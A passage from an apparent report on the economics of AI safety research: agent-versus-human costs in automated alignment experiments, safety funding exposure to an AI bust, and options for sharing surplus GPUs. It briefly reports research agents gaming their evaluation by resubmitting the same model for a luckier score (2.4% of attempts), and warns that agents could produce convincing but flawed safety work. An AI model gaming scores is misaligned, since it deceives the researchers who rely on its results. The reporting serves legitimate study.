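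The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten faults, including on a test that the agents had not tried to optimise. The researchers also asked 28 people experienced in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents.

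Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The chips for 150 training attempts cost $188 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, excluding the chips used for scoring. Model use was therefore more than four-fifths of the bill. If rents fell to $1.00 per GPU-hour, the total would drop by only about 10%, because Anthropic sets the price of its model. Cheap chips would save much more if open-weight agents could do the same work, but the researchers did not test them.

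Agents can cost more than this. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, puts the cost of 800 hours of work in an April 2026 Anthropic study at $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. That may include costs that the $4 figure leaves out.

The approach works best when a test can show whether a method succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research lacks such tests, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving researchers confident that a dangerous model is safe. Chen and colleagues share some of this concern and limit their claims to faults that existing tests can measure. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

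Chip prices would matter more if the experiments became longer. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only after a model has worked for days. If each attempt used an eight-chip server for two days, 150 attempts would take 57,600 GPU-hours, which would cost $144,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $57,600 at $1.00. The chips would probably cost far more than the agents, and a university might be able to afford the work only during a glut.

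### What a bust would do to safety budgets

Spending on AI safety grew quickly during the boom. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, since some money passes through two funders and a few estimates include other causes.

More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (now Meta). Meta's advertising income gives Moskovitz's fortune some protection, but a fall in technology shares would still reduce it. Another $250 million was due to come from the OpenAI Foundation, the funder most directly exposed to a bust because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

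Many safety organisations have several funders who depend on the same few fortunes. The research group FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, provided $34 million. Funding has been lost suddenly before, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed a large planned source of money that other donors only partly replaced, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*.

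Some funding sources are safer. The Astralis Foundation, which expected to give about $100 million in 2026, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Governments also fund much academic work. Of the papers whose type of funder Hao and colleagues could identify, 85% had government money. But Allen and Taufer report that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, though its total funding held steady.

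Even a small cut in funding could outweigh the savings on chips. Suppose a group employs five people at $150,000 each and uses 50,000 GPU-hours a year. Its budget is $875,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $800,000 at $1.00, so a 9% cut in funding would cancel the savings. A group that spent half its budget on chips could lose 30% of its funding and still do as much work.

Companies also give away computing. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* lists up to 30,000 H100-hours per project from Nvidia, worth $75,000 at $2.50 an hour, and up to $3.5 million of Microsoft cloud services for some NAIRR projects. A company under financial pressure might end such grants, but idle chips would make them cheaper to give. A donated hour costs the owner $2.50 in lost rent during a shortage, but only the running cost, perhaps $0.22 to $0.40, if the chip would otherwise stand idle.

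A bust would also put people with rare skills out of work, including some from companies' own safety teams. Besiroglu and colleagues name the lack of engineers who can run large clusters as one cause of the gap between academia and industry. If talent limits more projects than computing does, as CSET found, these people might be worth more to independent laboratories than the chips. But somebody would have to pay them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gives people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety, had awarded $9.15 million by November 2026, enough to employ about 60 people for a year at $150,000 each.

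### Ways to buy, borrow or rent the surplus

Universities could buy chips together. If a group bought 128 used H100s in a glut for $5,000 each, including their share of the servers, and ran them for three years, the purchase would cost $0.19 per available GPU-hour. Running them in a hall the universities already have would add about $0.22, for a total of $0.41 per hour whether or not the chips are used. At a market rent of $1.00, buying would be cheaper than renting only if the chips were busy more than 41% of the time, which is how busy Delta's H100s were. In rented space they would have to be busy more than 77% of the time, which few academic clusters could be sure of achieving.

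Shared clusters have worked before. Oxford leads the JADE consortium of 20 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Nvidia's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’*. In 2024 the University of Memphis used NSF money to open the iTiger cluster for a region where many colleges had few GPUs. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) reports that the university also gave researchers seed grants, because many people in the region had little experience with such machines.

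Donated hardware still costs money to run. With engineers' pay spread over 1,000 chips, an eight-H100 server costs about $15,000 a year to run in an existing hall and $41,000 in a rented one. A department that spent half an engineer's time on a single server, at $50,000 a year, would add $0.71 to the cost of every GPU-hour. A lender with 50 unsold servers would therefore do more good by giving them to one national centre than to 50 departments.

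Renting chips for several years avoids the need for a data hall and most of the staff. A three-year contract for 256 H100s at $1.00 per GPU-hour would cost $6.7 million. If rents fell 18% a year, the market rate would be $0.67 in the third year, and the contract price could look high. The supplier may also go bankrupt before the contract ends. A bankrupt neocloud can drop a contract, and a customer that has paid in advance may have to wait with other creditors to get its money back, so universities would be safer paying monthly.

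The closest real example is Nvidia's pledge in October 2026 to donate computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia said it would deliver $50 million a year through cloud companies based in Britain. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would keep about 2,300 H100s running all year. If the market price fell to $1.00, it would keep about 5,700 running, provided Nvidia valued the hours at that price. When wallstreet-online's *250 Millionen US-Dollar* reported the pledge, the providers and commercial terms had not been settled, so British officials could still ask for a price that falls with the market.
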